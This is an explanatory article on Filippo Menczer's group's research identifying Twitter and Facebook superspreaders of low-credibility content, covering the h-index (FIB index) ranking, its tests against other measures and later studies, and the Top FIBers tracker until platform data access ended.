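# Filippo Menczer's Research on Superspreaders of Low-Credibility Content and the Top FIBers Tracker

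## What is a superspreader of low-credibility content, and what was known before this study?

Filippo Menczer is a computer scientist at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), a research centre that studies how information spreads online. His group built two tools that other researchers use widely. Hoaxy tracks links to unreliable websites on Twitter, and Botometer estimates how likely an account is to be automated. In 2022 Menczer and four co-authors posted *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2022), which the journal PLOS ONE published in 2024. In the paper, a superspreader is an account that introduces links to unreliable sources that other people then share widely.

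A platform could sharply cut the spread of low-credibility content by acting on a handful of accounts if those accounts start most of it, but not if thousands of accounts each contribute a little. By 2022 several research teams had reported that the spread was very concentrated, but they had counted different things and often used "superspreader" for different kinds of accounts.

### Rating sources instead of claims

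Researchers measuring misinformation on a platform cannot check every claim, so they need another way to decide which posts count. In an earlier study from Menczer's group, *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) selected articles by source. They tracked everything published by 120 websites that news and fact-checking organisations had listed as routinely running false or misleading stories. They collected 389,569 articles in under eleven months, far more than fact-checkers could read. They also believed that the people behind such sites set out to deceive, so the sites' whole output mattered, not only the stories that had been checked.

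The usual definition of a fake news outlet, from David Lazer and colleagues (2018), is a publisher that looks like a news organisation but lacks the "editorial norms and processes" that make news reliable. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) adopted this definition and so used "fake" to describe the publisher rather than the story. DeVerna and colleagues prefer the milder term "low-credibility". They define a low-credibility source as a website that professional raters judge unreliable, and low-credibility content as any post that links to one, whether or not the linked article is true.

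Once a list exists, a program can check the web addresses in millions of tweets against it. The program applies the same rule to every account, so researchers can compare accounts.

The rule makes mistakes in both directions. It counts accurate articles if they appear on a listed site, and it isn't always clear which sites belong on the list. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, built their list from the nine criteria of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites on matters such as whether they correct errors. Their list agreed with NewsGuard's own ratings on 5,384 of 5,509 sites. Of the other 125, 96 were rated low-credibility by NewsGuard but not under their rule, which was stricter about what counts as low-credibility. Most of these 96 had failed on points like naming their owners or authors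 but often published factual stories.

The definition of a low-credibility source can change the totals considerably. Grinberg and colleagues sorted their sources into three classes. Sites that published almost nothing but fabrications supplied 0.7% of the political links that reached the feeds of the people they studied. Sites with a flawed editorial process supplied 2.4%, and sites about which the annotators were less sure supplied 1.9%. Counting only the first class would have missed most of the links that the broader definition included.

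Source lists also make the opposite mistake of missing misleading posts that link to a good source or to nothing at all. *Repeat Offenders* (2020) has examples of both. It was published by the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of university and other research groups that tracked false claims about the 2020 US election as they appeared. In one example, KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, accurately reported that a camera had apparently caught someone dumping bags of mail in a car park. Twitter users on the left and the right then shared the story as proof that postal voting could not be trusted. In the other, the activist Charlie Kirk accused a member of Congress of a role in a ballot fraud scheme, without evidence or a link, and was retweeted over 46,000 times.

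The alternative is to start from claims, as the Partnership did. In *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization*, Kennedy, Wack and colleagues (2022) extended its work to 456 stories about the election. That took months of reports from people watching the platforms, and they point out that some of the tweets attached to a misleading story are questions, opinions or corrections rather than falsehoods. A source list is more workable for ranking accounts over many months, though it tends to understate the role of people who mislead with true stories.

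### Three roles behind one word

"Superspreader" can mean an originator, which is the first account to post a link; a sharer, which posts a great many links; or an amplifier, which passes on what others have posted. In a study of retweets, however, the originator is the account that wrote the tweet, even if many others had already tweeted the same article.

Suppose three accounts leave this record in a month, counting only links to low-credibility sources:

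| Account | Links it tweeted itself | Retweets those tweets drew | Other people's tweets it retweeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Which account is the superspreader depends on the measure. A ranks first by retweets received. B ranks first by total links shared, with 300 of its own or other people's, while A ranks last with two. C ranks first by retweets made, but it doesn't appear in the ranking by retweets received because it wrote nothing.

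Another problem remains however accounts are ranked: Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet and don't record the path in between. If 400 of A's 1,000 retweets came from people who saw the tweet only because C had passed it on, A still gets credit for all of them. Shao and colleagues mention this limit in their own maps of who retweeted whom. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) makes the general point that analyses that take platform data at face value exaggerate the influence of original posters and understate that of the accounts in the middle. DeVerna and colleagues study originators and leave amplifiers to later work.

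The person who posts a successful tweet also didn't necessarily come up with the claim in it. *Repeat Offenders* describes a video of waste from a printing run, which Twitter users passed off as shredded ballot applications. Three unverified accounts passed it along, each adding something or removing context, before the actor James Woods quoted it as "Ballot fraud on video" and drew more than 2,000 retweets. Kate Starbird, one of the researchers behind the 456-story dataset, told Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Release Comprehensive Twitter Dataset of False Claims About The 2020 Election*, that politicians and media figures set the expectation of fraud but ordinary people produced many of the claims.

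### What the earlier studies counted

The best-known number on sharing in this field comes from Grinberg and colleagues, who matched US voter records to Twitter accounts and followed the 16,442 accounts in this panel that were active between August and early December 2016. They found that 0.1% of the panel made 79.8% of all shares from fake news sources. That is 16 accounts, as reported in Inquirer Technology's *On Twitter, tiny fraction of users spreading the most fake info* (2019). So few accounts are weak evidence for a claim about Twitter as a whole, and DeVerna and colleagues overstate the finding when they cite it as 0.1% of Twitter users. The median account in this group tweeted 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 times for the median panel member, and much of that was retweeting. Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many were "cyborgs", accounts that a person controls with some automation.

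A later study, *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024), strengthened the evidence for this finding with a panel forty times as large, made up of 664,391 registered voters, during the 2020 election. In that panel, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, accounted for 80% of the tweets that linked to fake news sources. The researchers chose the 80% cut-off to define a supersharer; the result is how few people it took to reach it. The paper came out two years after the preprint by DeVerna and colleagues and did not use their data or measures, though the two panel studies share a method and Grinberg worked on both.

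On average, 74.7% of a supersharer's tweets were retweets, so supersharers mostly amplified what others had written. The researchers estimated that at most 7.1% of them were bots and found no sign of widespread automation, which counts against the cyborg idea. In the panel, 5.2% of people followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to the average follower from the accounts they followed. These findings don't show who wrote the tweets that supersharers passed on.

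Menczer's group had earlier reached a quite different view of automation. Shao and colleagues collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to their 120 sources between May 2016 and March 2017. They called the accounts that shared these links most actively "super-spreaders" and ran Botometer on a sample of them. Botometer classed 33% of that sample as bots, compared with 6% of a random sample of all accounts that had shared at least one link. That 6% produced 31% of the tweets. Bots were especially common in the first seconds after an article appeared, and they often mentioned popular users, presumably to get retweets.

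The gap between 33% and 7.1% probably owes much to which accounts were in the data. A panel of accounts matched to real voters can include few bots, while Shao and colleagues looked at all accounts. A second test in their paper is more telling. They removed accounts from the retweet network one at a time and measured how much the spread fell. It fell most when they removed the accounts that other people retweeted most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Shao and colleagues therefore found bots when they ranked accounts by activity, but mostly humans when they used the same tweets to rank accounts by influence.

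Before the 2020 vote, the Election Integrity Partnership examined 43 misleading stories about voting that over 600,000 Twitter users had discussed. It credited retweets to the users who wrote the original tweets and found that 35 users accounted for more than half of all the retweets. Some of those 35 had written only one very successful tweet. When the analysts counted only users with at least three original tweets that each had 1,000 or more retweets, 20 accounts remained, with about 20% of the retweets. The share fell partly because the list was shorter, but the drop suggests that one-off hits account for a fair amount of the concentration in a single snapshot.

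After the election, the Election Integrity Partnership widened its analysis to 153 incidents and 21.9 million tweets. Its *EIP Final Report* names 21 "repeat spreaders", accounts with widely retweeted original tweets in at least ten incidents. Fifteen of them were verified. Even among these accounts, the ranking depends on the measure used. James Woods came first by number of incidents, with 27, but Donald Trump's account, joint fourth with 21, drew almost five times as many retweets. The analysts had selected incidents partly because they spread widely, which favours accounts with large audiences.

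In March 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, attributed up to 73% of anti-vaccine content on Facebook to twelve leading anti-vaccine activists, whom it called the "Disinformation Dozen". In August Facebook's head of content policy, Bickert (2021), replied in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content, and that the CCDH had examined only 483 items from 30 groups without explaining how it chose the groups.

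The Center's chief executive replied the same day in *Fact-Checking Facebook’s Latest Disinformation Campaign* (Ahmed, 2021), objecting that Facebook had divided by all vaccine content rather than anti-vaccine content alone. The objection is fair, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two figures. If that were the only difference, anti-vaccine posts would have drawn just 0.07% or so of all views of vaccine content. The two sides also counted different things. The Center counted shares, and credited the twelve with any item that featured one of them or came from a connected website, no matter who posted it. Facebook counted views of the twelve's own posts and of links associated with them. Strictly speaking, the Center was measuring a fourth role, that of the person who makes the material.

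Bickert's argument about the sample was stronger than Ahmed's. Ahmed replied that the content had been posted or shared over 689,000 times, but those are shares of the same 483 items, and a large number of shares does not make the choice of items representative. On Twitter, where the Center searched by keyword instead, it found that the twelve featured in only about 17% of anti-vaccine tweets. CCDH (2021) later told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Facebook's internal research had shown the Center's findings to be "largely correct", though that is the Center's own interpretation of the research. Facebook never disclosed how many views vaccine misinformation received, which would have settled the matter.

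DeVerna and colleagues cite most of this work and conclude that there was "no agreed-upon method" for identifying superspreaders. These studies also described concentration only in the period they looked at. None of them ranked accounts by a fixed measure in one period and then checked how much of the spread the same accounts started in the following months. This second gap matters at least as much to a platform, which can only act on what an account will do next, because an account might top a ranking because of one lucky tweet and never spread much again. DeVerna and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that would predict future superspreaders and needed only simple data that most platforms have, such as reshare counts.

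## Can superspreaders be identified in advance, and how much of the spread starts with them?

DeVerna and colleagues tested whether a simple measure could predict which Twitter accounts would spread low-credibility content. They ranked accounts on their record in January and February 2020, then counted the retweets that the same accounts' low-credibility posts received from March to October. The top ten accounts in the best ranking received over a third of all such retweets.

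### The data and the four measures

The tweets came from the Decahose, Twitter's 10% sample of public tweets. The researchers kept every tweet that linked to one of the 738 websites on Iffy+, a list of low-credibility sources that professional fact-checkers compiled. That gave them 2,397,388 tweets by 448,103 users. They ranked the 47,012 users who wrote at least one such tweet of their own in the first two months.

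A 10% sample should get a large account's share of retweets about right, because it reduces that account's retweets and everyone else's in the same proportion. It misses small accounts much more often. An account that posted one link and got no retweets had about a 90% chance of being left out of the data.

The researchers ranked the accounts by four measures:

- Popularity is the account's average number of followers over the two months.
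- Influence is the total number of retweets that the account's low-credibility posts received.
- The h-index is the largest number h such that the account has h low-credibility posts with at least h retweets each.
- Bot Score runs from zero to one and estimates how likely the account is to be automated. It comes from BotometerLite, a version of Botometer that needs only the profile details attached to each tweet, so the researchers could score accounts as they were in early 2020.

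Suppose an account posts five links to low-credibility sources, and the posts receive 9, 7, 4, 3 and 1 retweets. Its Influence is 24, the total number of retweets. Its h-index is 3, because at least three posts have three or more retweets, but fewer than four have four or more. A second account posts one link and gets 500 retweets. Its Influence is 500, but its h-index is 1 and would stay at 1 no matter how many retweets that post received. The second account therefore ranks much higher by Influence but lower by h-index.

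The h-index comes from academia, where it counts a scholar's papers and their citations. The study's preprint, *Identification and characterization of misinformation superspreaders on social media* (2022), called the Twitter version the False Information Broadcaster (FIB) index. Neither the FIB index nor Influence counts quote tweets, since people often quote a post to criticise it.

### Removing accounts from the later months

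The researchers then took the retweet network for March to October and removed accounts from it in ranked order, a method known as dismantling. Shao and colleagues had done the same in another study from Menczer's group, *Anatomy of an online misinformation network* (2018), where removing just the ten most retweeted accounts greatly reduced the spread. But they ranked accounts by the same retweets that they then removed, so the study couldn't show whether anyone could have picked the accounts beforehand.

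The share of low-credibility content that disappears with account *i* is

$$M_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_{k,j} w_{kj}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times account *j* retweeted low-credibility posts by account *i*. The top line adds up the retweets that *i* received, and the bottom line adds up the retweets that all accounts received. If *i* drew 2,000 retweets out of 100,000, then $M_i$ is 2%. An account's share is the same whichever ranking is under test. The rankings differ only in the order in which they remove accounts, and a good one removes the accounts with the largest shares first.

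For comparison, the researchers also ranked the candidates by the retweets they later received. Nobody could have made that ranking in February, but it gives the best score any ranking could achieve.

| Accounts removed | Share removed, ranked on January–February data | Share removed with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 34.6% (h-index), 34.3% (Influence) | 38.1% |
| Top 1,000 | 73–78% (range for the two measures) | 81% |

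Removing the ten accounts with the highest h-index would have eliminated about nine-tenths as many retweets as removing the best possible ten. Removing every candidate would still have left about 13% of the retweets, which went to accounts with no low-credibility posts in the January and February data. Some of those accounts had presumably not posted such content before, and others may have posted it earlier without appearing in the sample.

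The h-index and Influence did equally well at the top of the list, and Influence did significantly better only after more than 50 accounts were removed. It is a little surprising that Influence did so well, because it makes no allowance for lucky tweets. Over two months, one-off hits evidently didn't push many of the important accounts out of the top places. DeVerna and colleagues prefer the h-index because the accounts it picks post less material from other sources.

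Ranking accounts by popularity worked much worse. Removing the ten accounts with the most followers removed almost no low-credibility content, probably because many very popular accounts link to a low-credibility source only once or twice. *Investigating Italian disinformation spreading on Twitter* (2020) gives an example from the months before the 2019 European elections. Matteo Salvini, the leader of the far-right Lega party, had over two million followers and posted one story from a listed site. The story was true, and it drew over 1,800 shares. He would rank near the top by followers but have an h-index of 1. Still, among the accounts that the h-index and Influence ranked highest, those with more followers tended to receive more low-credibility retweets later, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

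Bot Score performed worst. Removing more than 2,000 accounts in order of Bot Score left most of the low-credibility content in place. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that bots rarely originate such content, though they may help to spread it. The scoring rule also understates any role bots play in spreading content, because removing an account removes only the retweets it received, not those it made.

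Shao and colleagues removed both the retweets an account made and those it received, and bots mattered more in their results. Removing likely bots was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. It also worked well for reducing total retweets, but only after about 10% of the 227,363 accounts, or more than 22,000, had been removed. A bot score is therefore a poor way to draw up a short list of accounts, even under this more favourable removal rule.

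### What a third of the retweets means

The 34.6% is a share of retweets, so it leaves out tweets that nobody retweeted. The ten accounts didn't write a third of the tweets that linked to low-credibility sources. DeVerna and colleagues don't make this clear when they write that ten accounts originated over 34% of the "low-credibility content".

The figure also doesn't measure how many people saw the posts. One retweet by an account with a million followers can reach more people than a hundred retweets by accounts with fifty followers each, but both the ranking and the test count every retweet equally. Retweet data also can't show whether anyone believed the linked articles.

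The researchers also describe the ten accounts as 0.003% of those active in the eight months. That percentage is so low partly because the total, roughly 394,000 accounts, includes people who only retweeted. Ten accounts are about 0.02% of the 47,012 candidates, which is still an extreme concentration.

The study also used only one split of the data, which came from an unusual year with a pandemic and a US presidential election. A different two months might have produced a different top ten and a higher or lower share, so tests on other data are important.

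### Later tests of the h-index

Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, tried to improve on the h-index by giving more weight to recent behaviour. They divided the ranking period into fortnights and calculated an h-index for each one. An account's score is the average of its previous score and its h-index for the latest fortnight. If an account has an h-index of 8, then 4, then 2, its score goes from 8 to 6 to 4. With the same values in the opposite order, the score goes from 2 to 3 to 5.5, ending higher because the largest h-index is the most recent.

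They tested the measure on two sets of tweets about COVID-19 from late 2020 to late 2021, one in Italian with 371,586 retweets and one in several languages with 1,118,697. In each, they ranked accounts using the first 80% of the retweets and tested the ranking on the rest. The source ratings came from NewsGuard. The table shows the share of low-credibility retweets that disappeared when the top accounts were removed.

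| Accounts removed | Italian, time-aware | Italian, plain h-index | Multilingual, time-aware | Multilingual, plain h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 33.3% | 32.6% | 41.7% | 34.1% |
| Top 10 | 45.8% | 40.4% | 45.2% | 51.3% |
| Top 20 | 52.8% | 43.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |
| Top 100 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 68.4% |

Verdolotti and colleagues present the time-aware version as clearly better and write that the multilingual results closely mirror the Italian ones, but the table doesn't support this. For the top ten, the time-aware version does better than the plain h-index in the Italian data and worse in the multilingual data. For the top 100, the plain h-index does better in both. With lists this short, one or two accounts can decide the result. In the Italian data, extending the list from five accounts to ten raised the time-aware figure from 35.7% to 45.8%.

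A machine-learning model that combined six measures, including how often an account retweeted others and whether it seemed to act in concert with them, brought little improvement. Its top ten accounted for 45.8% in the Italian data, the same as the time-aware h-index, and 46.8% in the multilingual data, less than the plain h-index. Retweeting activity became more useful to the model further down the ranking, where there are fewer successful originators to find.

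Verdolotti and colleagues found that the plain h-index used by DeVerna and colleagues also worked on new topics and languages. The ten accounts it ranked highest accounted for 40% to 51% of later low-credibility retweets. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 34.6%, because Verdolotti and colleagues removed the retweets an account made as well as those it received. The plain h-index predicted slightly better when calculated from a shorter history, which suggests that a platform wouldn't need to watch accounts for very long.

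Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Superspreaders*, compared 27 measures on tweets that endorsed conspiracy theories. They started with people who had used the hashtags #coronahoax or #virushoax in early 2020 and traced the accounts those people retweeted. They used a language model to identify posts that endorsed a conspiracy theory from their text, instead of relying on a list of websites. The final data covered 7,043 original authors.

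The candidate metrics included totals and averages of likes, replies, quotes and retweets, some of them weighted by the followers of the most popular retweeter. Averages per tweet did worst. The h-index did best for very short lists of accounts. The top seven accounts by h-index had written 12.35% of the conspiracy tweets in the data, compared with 13.43% for the best possible seven. For longer lists, the g-index did better. The g-index is the largest number g such that an account's g most retweeted posts have at least g² retweets in total, so very successful posts count for more than in the h-index. An account whose posts have 9, 7, 4, 3 and 1 retweets has a g-index of 4, because its top four posts have 23 retweets and 4² is 16.

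Kramer and colleagues do not describe testing the rankings on a later period. Their result therefore supports using the h-index to describe who matters in a set of tweets, but not to predict who will matter later. The low concentration is also hard to interpret, because the data include only authors retweeted by users of two particular hashtags.

### Who gets the credit for a retweet?

The most serious technical objection, raised by Menczer's own group, is that original posters get credit for retweets that came through somebody else. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, by DeVerna, Francesco Pierri and four others including Menczer, tests how much this could change a ranking.

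The researchers reconstructed possible retweet paths by assuming that people are more likely to have seen a post through an account that has many followers or shared it recently. Suppose A, who has 9,000 followers, posts a link. B, who has 1,000, retweets it 90 seconds later, and C retweets it ten seconds after that. The chance that C got the link from B is 10% based on followers alone and 99% based on timing alone, using one of the paper's settings for timing. It is about 55% if followers and timing count equally, 32% if followers get three-quarters of the weight, and 77% if timing does.

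The method draws a path at random according to those odds. The researchers did this 100 times for each of nine combinations of settings, using 10,000 tweets from the week of the 2022 US midterm elections and the retweets that followed. They ranked accounts by retweets received, once using Twitter's data and once using the reconstructed paths. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. On Bluesky, a smaller network, it was 0.45 to 0.61. In the reconstructions, the biggest accounts lost much of their influence, and 91% of Twitter users gained a little.

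The top 5% of Twitter accounts in the two versions also overlapped little, with accounts on both lists making up only about 10% of all those on either list. But 5% of the 128,930 users is over 6,000 accounts, and many of them can't have had much influence in either version. The comparison doesn't show whether a top ten would change as much. The tweets were also about the midterms in general, whatever they linked to, so the numbers don't carry over directly to the superspreader study.

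The researchers don't regard their reconstruction as more accurate than others. Nobody outside the platforms has data on who saw what, and if a person saw the same post twice before sharing it, even a platform would have to guess which viewing led to the share. The paper shows that the ranking depends heavily on an assumption nobody can check, but it can't determine the correct ranking.

This undermines any claim about who persuaded whom to share, but the dismantling result still holds as a count of retweets. When Twitter deletes a post, its retweets disappear too, however people came across the post. If the ten accounts had posted nothing from March to October, the retweets that made up the 34.6% could not have existed.

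### Would someone else have posted the same link?

Dismantling may overstate the effect of removing an account, because it leaves out anything the account's audience would have shared instead. Many people often post the same article, so if the account with the most successful tweet about it had been removed, some of the people who retweeted that tweet might have found the article elsewhere and shared that version. Verdolotti and colleagues acknowledge that their own test also leaves out how users would react.

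In the Italian study, a few hundred accounts were involved in 90% of the retweet links between users, so removing them broke up the network quickly. But the number of different disinformation articles fell only roughly in proportion to the number of accounts removed. With over 20,000 accounts in the network, removing a few hundred would have left most of the articles available for others to promote. Those accounts might not have spread them as well, since an account with a large and willing audience is hard to replace. The US data from 2016 were more encouraging. Shao and colleagues found that removing the most retweeted accounts was also the best way to reduce the number of different articles.

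DeVerna and colleagues measured only retweets, so their results don't show how many articles would still have spread without the superspreaders. The results could also understate the effect of removing a superspreader. Someone who finds a link through a superspreader and then writes a new tweet about it counts as a separate originator, even though removing the superspreader might have prevented that tweet and its retweets.

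## Who were the superspreaders, and what did the Top FIBers tracker add?

To find out what kinds of accounts ranked highest, DeVerna and colleagues took the top 1% of accounts with an h-index above zero, 181 in all, and added the top 181 by Influence. The lists shared 112 accounts, so the combined group had 250. This group is much larger than the ten accounts that drew a third of the later retweets, and the paper does not profile those ten separately.

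### Sorting the accounts by hand

Two of the researchers independently assigned each of the 250 accounts to one of 16 categories, such as elected officials, entertainers or media outlets. They agreed on 211. Two colleagues then classified the other 39, and in 21 cases three of the four chose the same category. The team dropped the remaining 18 accounts.

Of the 232 remaining accounts, 128 were no longer active, mostly because Twitter had suspended them. The researchers couldn't classify these, so the profile covers only the 104 that were still active. It probably overstates the share of well-known people, because Twitter was less likely to suspend verified accounts and those with large followings.

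| Type of account | Number | Share of the 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 54 | 52% |
| Media outlets and people affiliated with them | 19 | 18% |
| Other, mostly small influencers | 14 | 13% |
| Organisations, intellectuals, other journalists and public services | 17 | 16% |

The political accounts discussed politics almost exclusively. Most were anonymous and strongly partisan, but the group also included pundits, strategists, Donald Trump Jr. and the official accounts of the Democratic and Republican parties. The small influencers had a median of about 14,000 followers and posted on various topics. A few accounts were in that group only because they tweeted in another language.

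Most of the media accounts had ties to the low-credibility sources. For example, @Breaking911 shares its name with Breaking911.com, a website on the list, and some people described themselves in their profiles as editors or executives of such sites. Their high h-index isn't surprising, since outlets have good reason to link to their own articles repeatedly. Among the rest, the paper names the self-described "climate science contrarian" Steve Milloy, the television host Sean Hannity, and the anti-vaccination organisation Children's Health Defense, whose chairman was Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

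Being on either list doesn't prove that the articles an account linked to were false, or that whoever ran it meant to mislead anyone. Most of these accounts also linked to low-credibility sources less than half the time. The researchers collected all the tweets that 123 still-active superspreaders posted in the first three months of 2020 and calculated the share of their links that went to low-credibility sources. The median was 7% for accounts on the h-index list and 3% for those on the Influence list. The means were much higher, at 22% and 17%, because some accounts linked to low-credibility sources far more often than the typical one.

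This comparison is the researchers' main reason for preferring the h-index, but it is fairly weak evidence. The two lists differ significantly in a rank-based test, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from −4 to +13 percentage points. The lists also share many accounts.

The finding on toxic language is also weaker than it sounds. DeVerna and colleagues used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a conversation. They averaged the scores of each account's original English-language tweets in the dataset. Superspreaders scored significantly higher than accounts in general, but only by 0.12 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen superspreader would score higher than a randomly chosen other account about 53% of the time, compared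 with 50% if there were no difference. Among the superspreaders, toxicity had almost no correlation with either the h-index (0.03) or Influence (0.08). So small a difference is weak support for the researchers' claim that toxic language makes the role of superspreaders worse.

### Political leaning and the choice of sources

The researchers recorded a political leaning for all political accounts, but for media accounts and journalists only if they were hyperpartisan. Of the 69 accounts with a recorded leaning, 63 (91%) were conservative. Those 63 accounts made up 61% of all 104 surviving accounts.

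One objection is that the source list may be biased. If the people who rate websites lean left, they may judge conservative sites more harshly, and a ranking based on their ratings would overrepresent conservatives even if both sides shared equally unreliable material.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, using data on 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Besides expert ratings of news sites, they used ratings by politically balanced groups of ordinary people and by groups of Republicans only. By both of these lay ratings, conservative users shared more links to untrustworthy sites. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports similar patterns in other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

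So the politics of professional raters can't explain the whole imbalance. In the same study, Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to have been suspended. If that also held for superspreaders, the suspended accounts that DeVerna and colleagues couldn't classify were probably at least as conservative as those that weren't suspended.

Ordinary people can only rate the sites that researchers show them. If researchers choose too many obscure conservative sites and too few liberal ones, even fair raters will produce a lopsided list. Site ratings also don't show whether the particular articles people shared were misleading.

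A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), avoids both problems by analysing Community Notes instead of using a list of sites. Community Notes is the system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts. Any participant can propose a note, and others vote on whether it is helpful. X's algorithm accepts the note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

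The researchers examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that users rated helpful, the Republican share rose to 70%, 2.3 times the Democratic share. If the imbalance had come from Democrats flagging their opponents, the agreement required for a helpful rating should have reduced it. In a random sample of 474,394 tweets, Democrats posted more than Republicans, so a surplus of Republican posts can't explain the result.

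Biased source raters are therefore very unlikely to have created the whole imbalance, though they could have exaggerated it. The superspreader study found more than ten conservative accounts for every liberal one, while Renault and colleagues found a ratio of 2.3 to one among flagged posts, or as low as 1.7 to one using a different method of inferring people's politics. These ratios aren't directly comparable, since the first counts accounts at the very top of a ranking in 2020 and the second counts posts on a platform under new ownership. A more direct test, which DeVerna and colleagues didn't run, would be to recalculate the h-index using only sites that a politically balanced panel had chosen and rated.

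### Superspreaders of science

Nothing in the formula for the h-index concerns credibility, so a different choice of links can produce a very different group of superspreaders.

Efstratiou, Russo and Luceri (2026), in *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication*, applied the h-index to 1.24 million tweets by 346,000 users about more than 25,000 COVID-19 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Using the same top-1% rule as DeVerna and colleagues, they identified 764 superspreaders. About 81% of these accounts sided with the scientific consensus on matters such as vaccines, and the other 19% were contrarians who consistently opposed it. The researchers assigned these labels mainly from patterns in who retweeted whom, which they had checked against a sample of tweets.

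About 61% of the pro-consensus superspreaders were physicians or scientists in relevant fields, compared with about 40% of the contrarian superspreaders. Many of the remaining contrarian superspreaders were experts in other subjects, such as law or economics. A language model classed 44% of the contrarian superspreaders' posts as emotionally neutral, compared with 32% of a random sample of contrarian posts. Emotion isn't the same as toxicity, but this difference is another reason to doubt that superspreaders typically use harsh language.

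A list like Iffy+ would probably miss the contrarians' posts, however selectively they presented the research, because they linked to real scientific papers.

Efstratiou and colleagues also looked for accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same posts within the same half-hour. They found a network of 306, of which 96% were contrarian. About 51% of the network's retweets went to contrarian superspreaders and only 6% to pro-consensus ones. The accounts it promoted most weren't the most popular contrarians on Twitter overall. The researchers found no sign that the network was automated and couldn't tell whether anyone had organised it. Still, a few hundred committed amplifiers could noticeably raise an account's h-index, so a high score may reflect their efforts as well as the account's wider appeal.

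### A public ranking every month

In May 2023 the Observatory on Social Media launched Top FIBers, a public website that listed the ten accounts with the highest h-index, or FIB index, on Twitter and on Facebook each month. The reports went back to January 2022. According to the Observatory's *top FIBers* documentation, DeVerna was in charge of the analysis and the Facebook data.

According to the university's announcement, *Top FIBers dashboard tracks superspreaders of low-credibility information online* (2023), a website had to meet three criteria before links to it counted:

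- It had a low credibility rating.
- Its category was either "conspiracy/pseudoscience" or "questionable/fake news".
- Its score for factual reporting was low or very low.

The website Iffy.news compiled the list from news source ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation. A strong political slant wasn't enough by itself to put a site on the list. But every rating came from one organisation, so any bias in its judgments would carry over into the ranking.

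The team updated the list of sites before each report, whereas the study had used the same 738 sites throughout. The updates kept the list current but made it harder to compare months, because an account could enter or leave the top ten when raters changed a site's rating, even if the account was posting as before.

More importantly, Top FIBers reported who ranked highest but, unlike the study, didn't check its rankings against later months. The study had tested the h-index only on Twitter. The h-index's success there is some reason to expect it to work on Facebook, but the two platforms have different kinds of accounts and ways of sharing posts, so the Facebook ranking rested on less evidence.

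The tracker also named far more accounts than the study did, and the university described them in stronger terms. Its announcement quotes Menczer as calling superspreaders "bad actors", though the Observatory on Social Media's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) attributes the same sentence to DeVerna. A count of reshared links can't establish anyone's motives, although some of the accounts may well have deserved the description. *Finding Fibbers*, an article in Indiana University's magazine, went further, comparing the ranking to the FBI's list of wanted fugitives. It also said the tracker often showed disinformation on both sides of politics, but gave no numbers to compare with the study's 91%.

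The website showed ten accounts per platform, but the team saved the top fifty in a public archive, Indiana University's *Top FIB Misinformation Superspreaders* (2024). Researchers could use it to follow up on the study by checking how long accounts stayed near the top from month to month. The archive's last update was on 1 August 2024. Judging by the file sizes, the team saved lists for both platforms until about mid-2023 and only Facebook lists after that.

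### How the platforms closed their data

Twitter began restricting access to its data after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The Observatory stopped receiving Twitter data in mid-2023, according to its annual report, only weeks after Top FIBers launched. The staff signed two open letters against the restrictions and had to change their plans for several tools.

The change also made the original study harder to repeat. Under their contract with Twitter, DeVerna and colleagues could publish only the ID numbers of the tweets they used. Anyone who wants the full tweets has to request them from X, which is unlikely to supply those from suspended or deleted accounts. More than half of the superspreaders the researchers classified are suspended or deleted accounts.

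The Facebook half of the tracker lasted another year. It depended on CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for searching public posts, which the company shut down on 14 August 2024. Ortutay (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Meta shut it down despite protests from researchers and nonprofit groups. DeVerna said that Top FIBers could not continue because it had no workable alternative to CrowdTangle for finding posts that linked to particular websites.

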